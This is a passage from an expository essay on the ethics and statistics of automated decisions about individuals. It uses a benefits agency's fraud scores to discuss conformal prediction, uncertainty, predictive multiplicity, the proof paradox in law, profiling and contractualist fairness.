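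This is a good reply to anyone who thinks scores are entirely arbitrary. An agency that tolerates widespread disagreement between well-tested models has neglected a fault it could repair. But the agency can repair it only if the class is large enough to investigate, and the carer's class has four people.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers with a guaranteed rate of success, may seem to offer the claimant something firmer than a score. Its guarantee does not depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. The agency could apply it as follows:

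1. It takes 99 old claims whose true answers it knows.
2. For each claim it computes a misfit, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. It ranks the 99 misfits and takes the 90th smallest as a cut-off.
4. For a new claim, it keeps every answer whose misfit would not exceed the cut-off. The resulting set may contain "overclaim", "entitled", both or neither.

If the new claim comes from the same source as the old ones, its true misfit is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it falls at or below the cut-off, and when it does, the set contains the right answer.

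The 90% is an average over people. Suppose the sets are right for 95% of claimants with steady earnings, who make up four-fifths of the total, and for 70% of claimants with irregular earnings. The overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets are wrong six times as often for claimants with irregular earnings.

The guarantee also averages over useful and useless answers. A set that contains both "overclaim" and "entitled" always includes the right answer but doesn't help decide the claim. If 40% of claims get such a set, all the errors are among the other 60%, so an overall error rate of 10% means that one in six of those claims is wrong (10 ÷ 60). These are the claims an agency would be inclined to decide automatically.

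A group-wise guarantee fixes the first of these faults. The agency computes a separate cut-off for irregular earners, so that their sets also contain the right answer 90% of the time. This usually means that more of their sets contain both answers, so more irregular earners will have to wait for a caseworker. That may well be better than a 30% error rate, but it doesn't make the model's predictions about their claims any more accurate.

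A group-wise guarantee is still an average within each group, and it covers only the groups that someone has specified. It also requires old cases from each group, at least nine for a 90% guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee. With exactly nine, the cut-off for a 90% guarantee is the largest misfit among them. With eight or fewer, the method can guarantee 90% only by returning both answers every time. The agency can keep narrowing the group towards one particular claimant, but well before it reaches her, too few old cases will remain for the guarantee to be informative.

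### Chance, ignorance and the amount of evidence

A score of 0.95 leaves a doubt of 0.05, which can have several sources. One is chance in the outcome, or *aleatoric* uncertainty. Whether a borrower repays a loan depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, and nothing a lender could learn today would remove that doubt. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of deciding at birth whether to confine someone for life, based on a prediction of whether she will commit murder. Even a prediction that used every available fact about the newborn would be far too uncertain to justify confining her.

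A benefits agency can rarely attribute its uncertainty to chance in this sense. Whether a claim is an overclaim depends on facts that already exist, such as where the claimant lives and what she earns. The remaining 5% looks like chance only because the software doesn't read every field, and a phone call might remove that uncertainty.

Doubt can also come from limitations in the model. More knowledge would reduce this *epistemic* uncertainty. A score of 0.95 might reflect 1,900 overclaims among 2,000 similar past claims, or 19 among 20. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying frequency runs from about 94% to 96% with 2,000 claims, but from about 75% to nearly 100% with 20. With only 20 claims, the agency can't be sure that the frequency is above its 0.9 threshold.

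Adding detail about a person can increase this kind of doubt. Cen and Raghavan describe a medical rule that bases its prediction on the most similar past patients. If the rule uses a patient's height and weight from every year of her life, not just her current measurements, far fewer past patients will resemble her.

A probability also leaves out the amount of relevant evidence behind it, which the economist John Maynard Keynes called its *weight*. Suppose two claims each score 0.95, and thousands of past cases support both figures. The agency has a single match with travel records for one claimant, and payroll records, bank statements and a landlord's letter for the other. One more document could easily overturn the travel match but would probably matter less to the fuller file. New evidence adds weight even when it lowers the probability. A threshold on the score treats the two claims alike,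 so an agency that cares about the difference needs a separate rule about how much evidence it must have before it acts.

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tests such a rule on automated job interviews. An incomplete answer may fail to show that a candidate has a skill without showing that she lacks it, and a low score can easily make the two hard to tell apart. The study used 540 synthetic answers to interview questions in software engineering, customer support and operations. A language model wrote them to contain good evidence of a skill, evidence of bad practice, or too little evidence to judge, and produced three wordings of each. The strictest procedure advanced a candidate only if quotations from the answer supported all three criteria for the skill, and rejected her only if a quotation showed bad practice. It deferred the decision in all other cases, and also when equivalent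 wordings of the same answer led to different results.

The table gives the results for the 216 answers in the final test. "Disagreement" means that a decision differed from a reference judgement made largely by an AI system.

| Procedure | Share decided | Disagreement among decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores only | 71.3% | 1.95% |
| Evidence sorted into positive, negative and insufficient | 92.6% | 4.5% |
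| Sorted evidence, checked quotations and consistent wordings | 85.2% | 3.8% |

These figures do not show that attention to evidence reduces errors. Plain scores produced the least disagreement, but they also decided the fewest cases. The consistency check deferred eleven further decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference. The pattern of disagreements does support the distinction. When the procedure sorted evidence without the further checks, seven of its nine disagreements concerned answers written to contain too little evidence. Among the answers it decided, it disagreed with the reference on 12.1% of that group, compared with 2.9% of those written to show bad practice and none of those written to show the skill. The study used no real candidates or independent human judgements, so it can't establish how often employers make this mistake. It does show that software can record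 "not enough evidence" as a separate result, which a single score does not allow.

When the score is a confidence stated by a language model, an agency first needs to know whether it is calibrated. A model can rank its answers well and still be wrong about how reliable they are. Suppose it is right 80% of the time when it states 95%, and 55% of the time when it states 80%. The higher figure goes with better answers, but both figures are too high. If the agency corrected them against past results, no answer from this model would have a confidence above 0.80, so none would meet a threshold of 0.9.

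Chatrath and colleagues found differences between systems, which is a reason not to assume that a model's stated confidence is accurate. An agency would have to check each model on the kind of claim the agency handles, and check again when the model or the claims change.

### Equally good models with different results

Models can disagree about a person even when, unlike the bank and household models, they learn from the same data and perform equally well overall. This is called *predictive multiplicity*. Training a model involves many choices. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish choices that reflect knowledge of the subject from those that follow convention or are arbitrary, such as the random number used to start training. Different arbitrary choices can produce models that nobody has grounds to rank,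 and one may score a claimant above the threshold while another scores her below it.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a limit on how reliable a decision can be in this situation. Suppose again that the agency has no caseworkers, so it stops payments above 0.833 and pays otherwise. For a claimant with given features, there is some true probability of an overclaim among people with those features. If that probability is above 0.833, the data warrant stopping her payment, and otherwise they warrant paying her. The agency doesn't know the true probability and relies on a model's estimate. The bound is

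P(the model's decision differs from the warranted one) ≥ min{P(stop), P(pay)},

where the probabilities describe a random draw from the equally good models.

Suppose 70 of 100 such models score the claimant above the threshold, which would stop her payment, and 30 score her below it. The proof has two cases: if the data warrant stopping the payment, the 30 are wrong, and if the data warrant paying her, the 70 are wrong. The probability that a model drawn at random from the 100 is wrong about what the data warrant is therefore at least 0.30.

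The proof assumes that the claimant's recorded data contain no errors and that the agency's model is a random draw, with no good reason to prefer it to the others. The 0.30 is exact for a draw from these 100 models. If the 100 are a sample of all the models the training process could have produced, 0.30 is only an estimate of the bound, and Freiesleben and colleagues show that such estimates are too low on average.

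It would be easy to read too much into the bound. A claimant who has already lost her payment cannot conclude that there is at least a 30% chance that stopping it was unwarranted. If the data warrant stopping, all 70 models that stop her payment are right, and every error would have been a payment. The 0.30 applies before anyone knows which model the agency has drawn. Afterwards, her complaint is that 30 models with an equal claim to be used would have left her payment alone, and only chance kept the agency from using one of them. (Whether that is a ground for reversing the decision is a question for the section on contestability.)

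The bound also concerns what the data warrant, and they may warrant stopping her payment even though she is entitled to it. If the true probability that people with her features are not entitled is 0.9, this happens to one in ten of them. The bound falls to zero if all 100 models agree, but the models may still share a mistake, perhaps because investigators mislabelled the old claims used to train them all.

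How much the disagreement matters depends on how far apart the scores are. If all 100 lie between 0.81 and 0.86, a wrong decision probably adds little expected loss. At a true probability of 0.82, the expected loss is 0.90 for stopping and 0.82 for paying. If the scores run from 0.50 to 0.99, the true probability might be 0.55, where the expected loss is 2.25 for stopping and 0.55 for paying. The split could be 70 to 30 in either case, so an agency should look at the scores as well as the count.

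The agency could also average the 100 scores instead of picking one model. The bound would then no longer apply, because the agency would not be drawing a model at random. The random starting number would have much less influence on anyone's income, which seems a clear gain, but averaging would not correct mistakes that all the models share.

### The right to be an exception

Because different rules have different exceptions, Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker owes each person some consideration of whether the rule fits her case, and more consideration when more harm is at stake. They compare this with *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the United States Supreme Court held that a court may not impose the death penalty without considering the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence.

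Three factors determine whether a decision respects this right. *Individualisation* is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. *Uncertainty* includes both chance and ignorance, and too much of it can remain even when a rule uses every available fact. *Harm* is what the decision could do to her, and it determines how much individualisation the decision needs and how much uncertainty is acceptable. Before using a rule, the decision-maker should assess the harm, justify the level of individualisation, and show that the remaining uncertainty is acceptable given both. *Outliers Exist*, a shorter statement of the same framework, adds that no single consideration overrides the others.

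The right does not depend on whether the decision was correct. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that sentences defendants by coin toss. The rule will be correct about some defendants, but it violates every defendant's right because no court should use it for such a serious decision. A careful decision-maker can also make a mistake without violating anyone's right. So the ten cannot show that the agency wronged them merely by showing that it was mistaken. The 190 overclaimers might have a complaint if the agency was careless.

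The agency can claim to meet much of this standard already, because its threshold reflects the harm of a wrong stop. It does less well on individualisation, because a score of 0.95 from a single travel match leads to the same automatic stop as one from a full file. Cen and Raghavan don't say how much certainty is enough, and they leave how to measure harm to other work. To respect the right, an agency would still need something like the expected-loss calculation to set its thresholds, but it would also have to consider what information each score was based on.

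A sceptic will object that every judgement about a person generalises, including a caseworker's. When she reads a file and believes the claimant, she relies on her experience of people who produced similar payslips and told similar stories. Those people are her reference class, though she could not write it down, and she may be less accurate than the software. If generalising wrongs people who don't fit the pattern, she wrongs them too.

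Cen and Raghavan accept that people use rules and averages too, but argue that machines do so differently, for one thing in scale. Human errors vary, so a candidate whom one employer overlooks may appeal to the next, whereas a popular hiring algorithm can reject the same person at every employer that uses it. If many welfare agencies used one model, the same people could lose their benefits repeatedly, and the records of those decisions would then be used to train later models. This is a serious worry about shared software, but a weaker objection to a single agency that builds its own. Human prejudice can also follow a pattern. Agencies could avoid repeating each other's errors by using different models, although each claimant's result would then depend more obviously on which agency handled her case.

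They also argue that exceptions to data-driven rules are hard to anticipate, because a tiny change in the input, or one more training example, can sometimes reverse a prediction. This is true of some models but much less true of a simple points system, and caseworkers aren't perfectly consistent either.

Their best reply is that people can take in information nobody planned for, while most data-driven rules have fixed inputs. Suppose the carer explains that the deposits are loan repayments from her sister, and produces a letter to prove it. A caseworker can consider the letter even though the software has no field for it. The sceptic is right that the caseworker still generalises, since she has to judge whether people with letters like this one usually tell the truth. But she now generalises from evidence about this claimant's deposits in particular, and that evidence changes which past cases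 are relevant.

So the objection refutes the idea that people judge individuals while machines merely judge classes, but it leaves room for a duty to look for more evidence before doing serious harm. That duty need not always fall to a human reader. For example, the payroll check that HMRC dropped also relied on a generalisation, that people with signs of current work in Britain probably still live there, but it used a fact about each claimant that the travel records did not contain.

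## Statistical evidence and evidence about the individual

Courts faced a version of the carer's problem long before benefits agencies had software. In 1941 a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver into a parked car and did not stop. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street. A civil claimant normally has to show only that her claim is more likely true than false, and most of the buses on the street belonged to Rapid Transit. She lost both the case and the appeal, where the judge said that mathematical chances somewhat in her favour were not enough. Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, questions whether there are any chances other than mathematical ones.

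Philosophers call this puzzle the *proof paradox*, and discuss it through invented cases with cleaner numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) credits early versions to L. Jonathan Cohen, Charles Nesson and Judith Jarvis Thomson. Three cases come up constantly:

- In the *prison yard*, 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and one refuses to join in. Nothing shows which one refused. Jones was in the yard, so the probability that he took part is 0.99.
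- In the *blue bus* case, a bus injures somebody and nobody can tell whose it was. The Blue Bus Company runs 90% of the buses in the area.
- In the *gatecrasher* case, 1,000 people sit in the stands at a rodeo but only 300 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and they sue John, who was there.

Most philosophers who discuss these cases think that a court should not convict Jones, or find against Blue Bus or John. Yet they would let a court rely on a credible eyewitness, although witnesses lie and misremember, and few people would consider one 99% reliable. A court that follows both intuitions will sometimes reject statistical evidence that is more reliable than the testimony it accepts.

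The evidence in these cases is *bare statistical evidence*, which gives the frequency of a property in a group but does not distinguish between the group's members. The agency stops payments at a mean score of 0.95, and the evidence against Jones is stronger than that. If bare statistical evidence is the wrong kind of evidence for acting against a person, raising the threshold would not solve the agency's problem.

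### What bare statistics might lack

*Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao, 2023) presents Thomson's explanation as a causal one. Evidence is about an individual if his own actions caused it, as when a robber leaves DNA on a knife. On this account, a court should not convict Jones on the proportion of attackers in the yard, because that proportion seems to have no such link to him. But if Jones took part, his own act helped produce the figure, since without him there would have been 98 attackers instead of 99, and the figure is still no basis for convicting him.

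Enoch, Spectre and Fisher replace causation with a counterfactual test. Evidence is *sensitive* to a fact if it would most probably have been different had the fact been otherwise. A witness who says she saw Jones hit the guard would probably not have said so if he hadn't. If he hadn't hit the guard, the yard figure would have been 98 instead of 99, but a court prepared to convict on 99 would presumably convict on 98 too. Its verdict would then have been the same whatever Jones did, so on this test it should not convict him.

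Smith gives two counterexamples to using sensitivity as the test. In one, a witness truthfully reports seeing a blue bus, but she has a grudge against the bus company and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Her testimony is insensitive, yet a court that knows nothing of the grudge may reasonably accept it. In the other, people carry 100 televisions out of a shop during a riot, only one of them paid for, and the police stop Joe with one of the 100. If Joe stole it on impulse and would otherwise have gone home without a television, the evidence against him is sensitive, but "99 out of 100" is still not enough to convict him. Smith's deeper objection is that a court would have to know whether Joe was guilty before it could tell whether the evidence was sensitive, so it cannot use sensitivity to decide. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher suggest that testimony is distinctive because it is sensitive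 in the best cases, but Smith thinks they would need to develop this idea further.

However, they want courts to value sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If a court will convict everyone who was in the yard, a prisoner there has no legal reason to stay out of the crime. This is a good point about the prison yard, but it does not generalise easily. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, notes that reliance on statistics might instead encourage shoppers to get proof of purchase and bus companies to track their fleets. Chiao adds that people also have moral and social reasons to obey the law, so the effect on behaviour may often be small.

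Duncan Pritchard's explanation is based on how easily the court could have been wrong. A verdict is *safe* if it would also have been true in the situations that could easily have arisen. Jones could easily have been the prisoner who refused to join in, so convicting him would be unsafe, however probable his guilt. This account has difficulty with a trial at which several convincing witnesses all happen to be mistaken. The court should surely believe them, but its false verdict would be unsafe. As Ross explains, whatever actually happens is usually understood to be something that could easily have happened, so no false verdict can be safe.

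Smith's proposal avoids that difficulty. Evidence gives *normic support* to a conclusion if it would take more explaining for the evidence to be true and the conclusion false than for both to be true. If a witness says she saw Jones hit the guard and he didn't, there must be an explanation, perhaps that she lied or mistook him for somebody else. But if Jones is the one who refused, that needs no explanation, since one of the hundred did refuse and it might as well have been him. The court should therefore acquit him, and it can reach that conclusion from the evidence in front of it. Smith offers normic support as a requirement that can be added to high probability. He admits that he has not shown why it should matter to the law, whereas Enoch, Spectre and Fisher do offer an account of why sensitivity should. The hardest case for his view is a DNA match, because two people can match by chance,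 with nothing further to explain.

Sarah Moss thinks that a court needs knowledge, but that this can be knowledge that a defendant is *probably* liable. In a civil case, the court must know that the probability of liability is above one half. To know this, it must rule out certain possibilities of error. When the generalisation is about a person, these include the possibility that he is an exception to it. Cen and Raghavan similarly want decision-makers to presume that a person may be an exception. The evidence from the yard doesn't rule out that Jones is the exception, so the court lacks the knowledge it needs. Chiao objects that the blue bus case makes it unclear when the court must rule out this possibility. The generalisation could be about the driver or about the bus, which isn't a person, and it would be odd if the verdict depended on which description the court preferred.

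### The cost of refusing statistics

None of these explanations fits every case, which has encouraged some philosophers to doubt the intuition behind them. Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, builds up the blue bus case one statistic at a time. Blue runs 75% of the buses on the route and Red runs 25%. Tyre marks at the scene fit a brand found on 90% of Blue's buses and 5% of Red's. Then the police find a hubcap, of a type found on 96% of Blue's buses and 2% of Red's. If the tyres and hubcaps are independent, the odds that the bus was Blue's are

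(75/25) × (90/5) × (96/2) = 3 × 18 × 48 = 2,592 to 1,

compared with 3 to 1 on market share alone. Each item is a statistic, and yet it is hard to believe that the court should send the injured pedestrian away with nothing.

This is awkward for theories that take lotteries as their model. Somebody who can't know that she has lost a lottery with ten million tickets presumably can't know that she has lost three small lotteries in a row, so more statistics should not help. Ross thinks the case is especially difficult for sensitivity accounts, because the evidence would have been the same if a red bus had caused the accident. That argument seems hasty. The market shares would have been the same, but the hubcap came off the bus that crashed, and 98% of Red's buses would have left a different one. Perhaps the tyre marks and the hubcap were not bare statistics.

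Smith makes a similar point about *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), in which a court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. A logo is a sign of ownership, so if the truck belonged to someone else, that would need explaining, and learning the exact percentage doesn't make the logo a bare statistic.

Multiplying statistics also needs care. In *People v. Collins* (1968), California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a couple after a prosecutor had multiplied the frequencies of six features, including a beard and a moustache, to get odds of one in 12 million. He had treated the features as independent, although men with beards may well be more likely than other men to have moustaches.

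Courts already rely on statistical evidence from DNA *cold hits*, which are a problem for most of the theories. In a cold hit, DNA from a crime scene matches someone in a database whom nothing else connects with the crime. Ross imagines a sexual assault in a park by an attacker the victim cannot describe, and a DNA match with a one-in-ten-million chance of error. He reports that courts and legal scholars have been much more willing than philosophers to accept convictions in such cases.

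Forensic scientists usually report the probability that an unrelated person would match, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing this with the probability that a person who matches is innocent. If 60 million people were equally likely to have left the sample, about six others would match by chance, so the probability that the man on the database left it would be only one in seven. If only 100,000 people could have been in the area, that probability would be about 99%.

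Even at 99%, the theories disagree about whether a cold hit alone can justify a conviction. If the man did leave the sample, the match is sensitive to his guilt, because there would have been no match if he had not committed the crime. The incentives are sound too, because people do not expect to match a sample from a crime scene they have never visited. On the normic view, however, a chance match needs no explanation, so a court should not convict on a cold hit alone. Smith accepts that one could treat this either as a criticism of such convictions or as a reason to look for another theory.

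Refusing statistics can also be unjust to victims. A worker who breathed asbestos under several employers can rarely show which exposure made him ill, and British courts have accepted statistical evidence of risk as enough to hold an employer liable. Some American courts have divided liability for a harmful drug among its manufacturers by market share when patients could not tell whose product they had taken. Ross points out that this closely resembles the blue bus case.

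Chiao adds the example of *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which a man facing execution in Georgia had statistics showing that killers of white people were far more likely to receive the death penalty than killers of black people. The United States Supreme Court rejected his claim because he could not show that any official had discriminated against him in particular. A claimant who suspected that the agency's software was harsher on people like her would probably have the same kind of evidence. A blanket rule against bare statistics protects anyone who is accused, including institutions.

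### Machine predictions as bare statistics

Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, argues that the doubts about Jones's conviction extend to loans, medical referrals and social services. A calibrated score gives only the frequency of some property in a group, which is the same kind of information as Jones's presence in the yard. The argument runs roughly as follows:

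1. Some property makes a person merit a resource. An applicant merits a loan, for example, if she will repay it.
2. A decision-maker who allocates the resource must therefore have a justified belief about whether the person has that property.
3. Bare statistical evidence cannot justify such a belief.
4. An algorithm's score is bare statistical evidence.
5. So nobody should allocate resources on the strength of scores alone.

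Holm supports the second premise with Lara Buchak's work on blame. In the example, somebody leaves a phone in a room with Jake and Barbara, and it disappears. Even if men steal phones ten times as often as women, that isn't enough reason to blame Jake. It also wouldn't make sense to allow for the doubt by blaming him a little less than a proven thief. How much blame a thief deserves depends on the theft, and one should blame Jake only if one justifiably believes that he did it. Holm thinks merit works the same way, because an applicant earns a loan by having the relevant attribute, not by being likely to have it.

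One of Holm's own examples shows why the step from merit to belief is doubtful. A county uses software to decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. Hannah's case scores 3 out of 10, so nobody visits. This is alarming mainly because a 30% chance of mistreatment is far too high to ignore, which is an objection to the threshold. The belief requirement would not help her. The county could not justifiably believe from a score alone that she was being mistreated, so it could not justify visiting her, or even a child who scored 9, although a visit is how it would find out.

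The requirement has opposite results for the agency depending on its wording. If the agency may stop a payment only when it justifiably believes that the claim is an overclaim, it cannot stop any of the 200 based on their scores. If it may pay only when it justifiably believes that the claimant is entitled, it cannot pay most of the others, since a score of 0.02 is just as statistical as one of 0.95. The argument therefore cannot settle what the agency should do unless it has already been decided what happens by default.

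Holm also considers a challenge from Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, who ask which legal system you would choose for your children, one that convicts only on respectable kinds of evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Most parents would presumably choose the second. Holm replies that the legitimacy of an allocation depends on more than accuracy, but he finds his own conclusion hard to accept for eye disease, where specialists are scarce and software can identify the patients who need to see one as accurately as human experts can. He settles for the weaker claim that the bareness of the evidence is always a reason against relying on it, but that other values can outweigh that reason.

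Another response is that some of what software computes is more than a bare statistic. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) compare two American cases in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*. They use *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about software that predicts whether an offender will offend again, to raise problems for predictions that rest on bare statistics. Wisconsin is one of several states that use a risk tool called COMPAS for bail, sentencing and parole, according to Jorgensen (2021) in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*. The other case, *People v. Chubbs*, involved software in a DNA cold hit. Schmidt et al. argue that such a result may sometimes count as individualised evidence, because it gives normic support.

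This contrast has some merit. A prediction of reoffending is based on what happened to other people with similar records, and if this offender doesn't reoffend, no explanation is needed. DNA software analyses a sample that somebody left at the scene. But the argument in favour of DNA software uses Smith's standard to reach a result that Smith doubts, since he thinks a cold hit can be wrong through sheer chance. The argument against the prediction in *Loomis* is therefore more secure than the argument for DNA software.

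Chiao accepts that algorithms generally rely on statistical patterns, but denies that this disqualifies them, even in court. He starts from the claim that accuracy always counts in favour of a method, though other things may outweigh it. The opposing view, which he calls the Powerful Intuition, is that showing something to be true of many people just like you is very different from showing it to be true of you. He doubts that human judges respect this distinction, since they generalise just as caseworkers do. A judge who refuses bail because of a defendant's drug use or manner in court is relying on generalisations that she, unlike the designers of a risk tool, has probably never tested.

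Chiao also disagrees with Enoch, Spectre and Fisher about what it means for evidence to track the truth. They take a single case and ask what would have happened if the facts had been different, whereas he looks at a long run of cases, as one would with a medical test. Convicting everyone in the yard produces one false conviction, while acquitting everyone lets 99 attackers go free, and the better policy depends on how bad each mistake is. He adds that the statistic looks useless only because the example starts after the police have ruled out everyone else. If the 9,900 other people in town were also suspects, the rule "whoever was in the yard is guilty" would be wrong about only one person in 10,000.

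That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Jones gains nothing when the rule clears thousands of people, just as the ten gain nothing from an error rate of one in a thousand claims. Chiao himself says that ruling out people who were never really in question does not count in a method's favor.

Chiao has a better reply to Georgi Gardiner, who argues that a court wrongs an innocent man if all it can tell him is "you win some you lose some". Chiao finds this mysterious, because the man loses the same years of his life whether he was convicted on a witness's testimony or on a statistic. He seems right about the size of the loss. But when an error has an explanation, somebody may discover it, for instance by catching the witness in a lie, while there may be nothing to discover if Jones is simply the one in a hundred.

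In Chiao's view, the rule of law doesn't settle whether courts may rely on bare statistics. One strand requires courts to check that each use of state power is lawful in the particular case, which counts against bare statistics. Another requires them to treat like cases alike, which they can do only by generalising about which features of a case matter. He suggests that a sufficiently reliable speed camera could protect drivers from arbitrary fines without a judge hearing each officer's account. His argument removes a general objection to algorithmic adjudication, but whether a particular system is good enough still depends on how accurate it is and what is lost by using it.

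### Profiles and particular offences

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, criticise profiling on purely probabilistic grounds. If people with previous convictions commit 80% of the burglaries in an area and make up 1% of its population, learning that a suspect has a previous conviction seems to multiply the odds of his guilt by about 80. In *United States v. Vue* (1994), about two Hmong brothers accused of drug offences in Minneapolis, the corresponding figures were 95% and 6%, a factor of about 15. If the other evidence put the probability of their guilt at 50%, their ancestry would apparently raise it above 90%.

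Di Bello and his co-authors locate the mistake in the hypothesis. These figures bear on whether somebody commits burglaries at all, while a trial concerns one burglary. The ratio that matters is

P(profile | he committed this burglary) / P(profile | he did not commit this burglary).

The lower figure, the profile's share of the population, is about 1%, but nobody knows the upper figure. Previous offenders may commit 80% of all burglaries but a much smaller share of skilled daytime burglaries in wealthy streets. Without the upper figure, a court cannot say how strongly the profile supports guilt of this crime, or whether it does at all.

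Di Bello and colleagues reject the natural reply, which is to use the 80% until better information arrives. They compare this with trusting a witness without knowing how far away she stood or how good the light was. In their view, the court should admit that it can't tell what her evidence is worth, rather than assume that she is as reliable as the average witness. Not everyone will agree, since insurers routinely average over unknown details and profit from it. The argument also doesn't resolve the original paradox. Di Bello and colleagues don't count the prison yard or the gatecrasher as profiling, because being in a yard is not a stable trait with a plausible link to violence.

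This criticism applies less to the agency than to the police, because the agency's model was trained on claims and its score concerns a particular claim. But the criticism still applies in part. If the agency's legal ground for stopping a payment is that the claimant had undeclared wages in March, the overall frequency of overclaims does not establish it, because overclaims can also arise from savings, a partner's income or a move abroad.

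### Bank records and postcodes

Imagine two claimants who both score 0.95. The first gets this score because 95% of past claims from her postcode were overclaims, a figure set unrealistically high to keep the comparison simple. The second gets it from the bank model because of regular undeclared deposits. The agency's weights favour stopping both payments, and a policy of doing so would be wrong about one claimant in twenty in each group.

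Most of the theories would still distinguish the two cases. The first claimant would have had the same postcode whether or not she was overclaiming, and if she is entitled, there is nothing to explain. If the second has an undeclared job, the deposits came from it and would not be there without it. If she is entitled after all, something else explains them, such as the repayments from the carer's sister. Like the Hertz logo, the deposits are not a bare statistic, even with a 95% figure attached. Incentives also distinguish the cases, since a postcode rule penalises honest and dishonest claimants alike.

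Information from a claimant's own records can still be merely statistical evidence. Software might read her bank statements and give her a score of 0.95 because she shops late at night and pays her rent in two instalments, as many past overclaimers did. Like a postcode, these habits count against her only because they are associated with overclaiming by other people. For a record to be evidence about her own claim, it must be a trace of whatever would make that claim an overclaim. The agency cannot tell this from the score, so it has to examine what produced it.

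Deposits also give the agency an obvious question to ask her. If it stops the payment without asking, it gives up much of the advantage of such evidence.

Jorgensen uses a theory of fairness to draw a similar distinction. People often say that statistical prediction violates a *right to be treated as an individual*, but it is unclear what this right protects. It can hardly be a right to more personal treatment, because an algorithm with many variables can be more personal than a broad sentencing category, and the person may be worse off as a result. It could instead be a right to be presumed law-abiding until one's own conduct shows otherwise. That right covers arrest and trial, but it does not explain what could be wrong with using risk scores to sentence someone a court has already convicted.

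Jorgensen argues that the right protects a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. Wrongdoing by some people does not justify imposing extra burdens on others. Prediction is permissible in principle, but people must be able to know which facts count against them and to keep those facts from applying to them. Any burdens they can't avoid must be fairly distributed, or outweighed by benefits to the same people. Unchosen traits and signs of existing injustice may not be used as evidence of law-breaking. Jorgensen thinks this rules out the most common uses of prediction in bail and street policing, though it might allow some against white-collar crime.

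The postcode fails by that standard because poor claimants have little choice about where they live, and the honest ones would be penalised for their neighbours' dishonesty. Late-night shopping fails because nobody could have known that it counted. Undeclared deposits could pass if the agency announced beforehand that it looked for them. A carer who didn't know that her sister's repayments would count against her could still complain.

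### From verdicts to forecasts

Most of these theories are about verdicts, but many automated decisions are not much like them. Ross observes that a person can believe that somebody is *probably* guilty and act on that belief, whereas a court has to treat the defendant as guilty or let him go. The agency has more options. It can ask a claimant for documents, suspend her payment, declare that she was not entitled or accuse her of fraud. Asking for documents does not condemn her, so a bare statistic may be enough to justify it, as it may be for Hannah's visit. An accusation of fraud is close to a criminal verdict, and the doubts about convicting Jones apply to it almost unchanged. Suspending payment falls in between, because it temporarily treats the claimant as though the facts were against her.

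When a lender decides on a loan, the borrower has not yet defaulted, so there can be no witnesses to a default and no traces of one. Requiring the kind of evidence that an eyewitness provides would rule out nearly all lending, including by bank managers who know their customers. Chiao notes that some legal questions are themselves about probability. At a bail hearing, for example, the issue is whether the accused poses an elevated risk, and Di Bello and colleagues suggest that this is part of the reason people object less to profiles before trial. Jorgensen's requirements still apply, however, because they concern who bears the burden of a prediction, and a forecast can distribute burdens as unfairly as a verdict can. *Loomis* is hard to place because a sentence is punishment for a past crime, but the software's prediction concerns future ones.

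Hiring involves both judging whether an applicant can do the work now and predicting whether she will leave within a year. A sample of her work is good evidence of her present ability. An employer who rejects her because graduates of her university have tended to perform badly has relied on a statistic alone when better evidence was available. That is harder to defend than relying on one to predict how long she will stay.

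The agency's decision is more like a verdict than a lending decision, because records usually show, or someone knows, whether a claimant is working or has moved abroad, and the agency can often check before it stops the payments.

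## Justifying a risk of error to each person

More checking would reduce the agency's mistakes, but under any procedure claimants run some risk of losing money that the agency owes them. The expected-loss rule compares procedures by adding up what everyone stands to lose. A claimant can accept that the total is as low as the agency could get it and still ask why so much of it falls on people like her.

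According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, *contractualism*, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that a reasonable objection must rest on what a principle would do to a single person in a given position, so people cannot combine their objections. Nor can someone reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

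In Endörfer's example, killing Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. If we minimised total loss, the combined discomfort of enough people would outweigh Bob's death. Scanlon's test compares Bob's objection with each other person's separately, and Bob's is always stronger. The objections that count are those that people in a certain position normally have reason to make, so an unusually anxious person doesn't get a veto.

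### Before the event and after it

Bob's case is easy because we know who would die. The agency has to choose a procedure without knowing whose payment it will wrongly stop, and contractualists disagree about how to measure each person's burden. On the *ex ante* view, which looks at people's prospects before the event, a person's burden is the harm multiplied by her chance of suffering it. On the *ex post* view, which looks at the expected result, the full harm counts if somebody is almost certain to suffer it, even if we don't yet know who.

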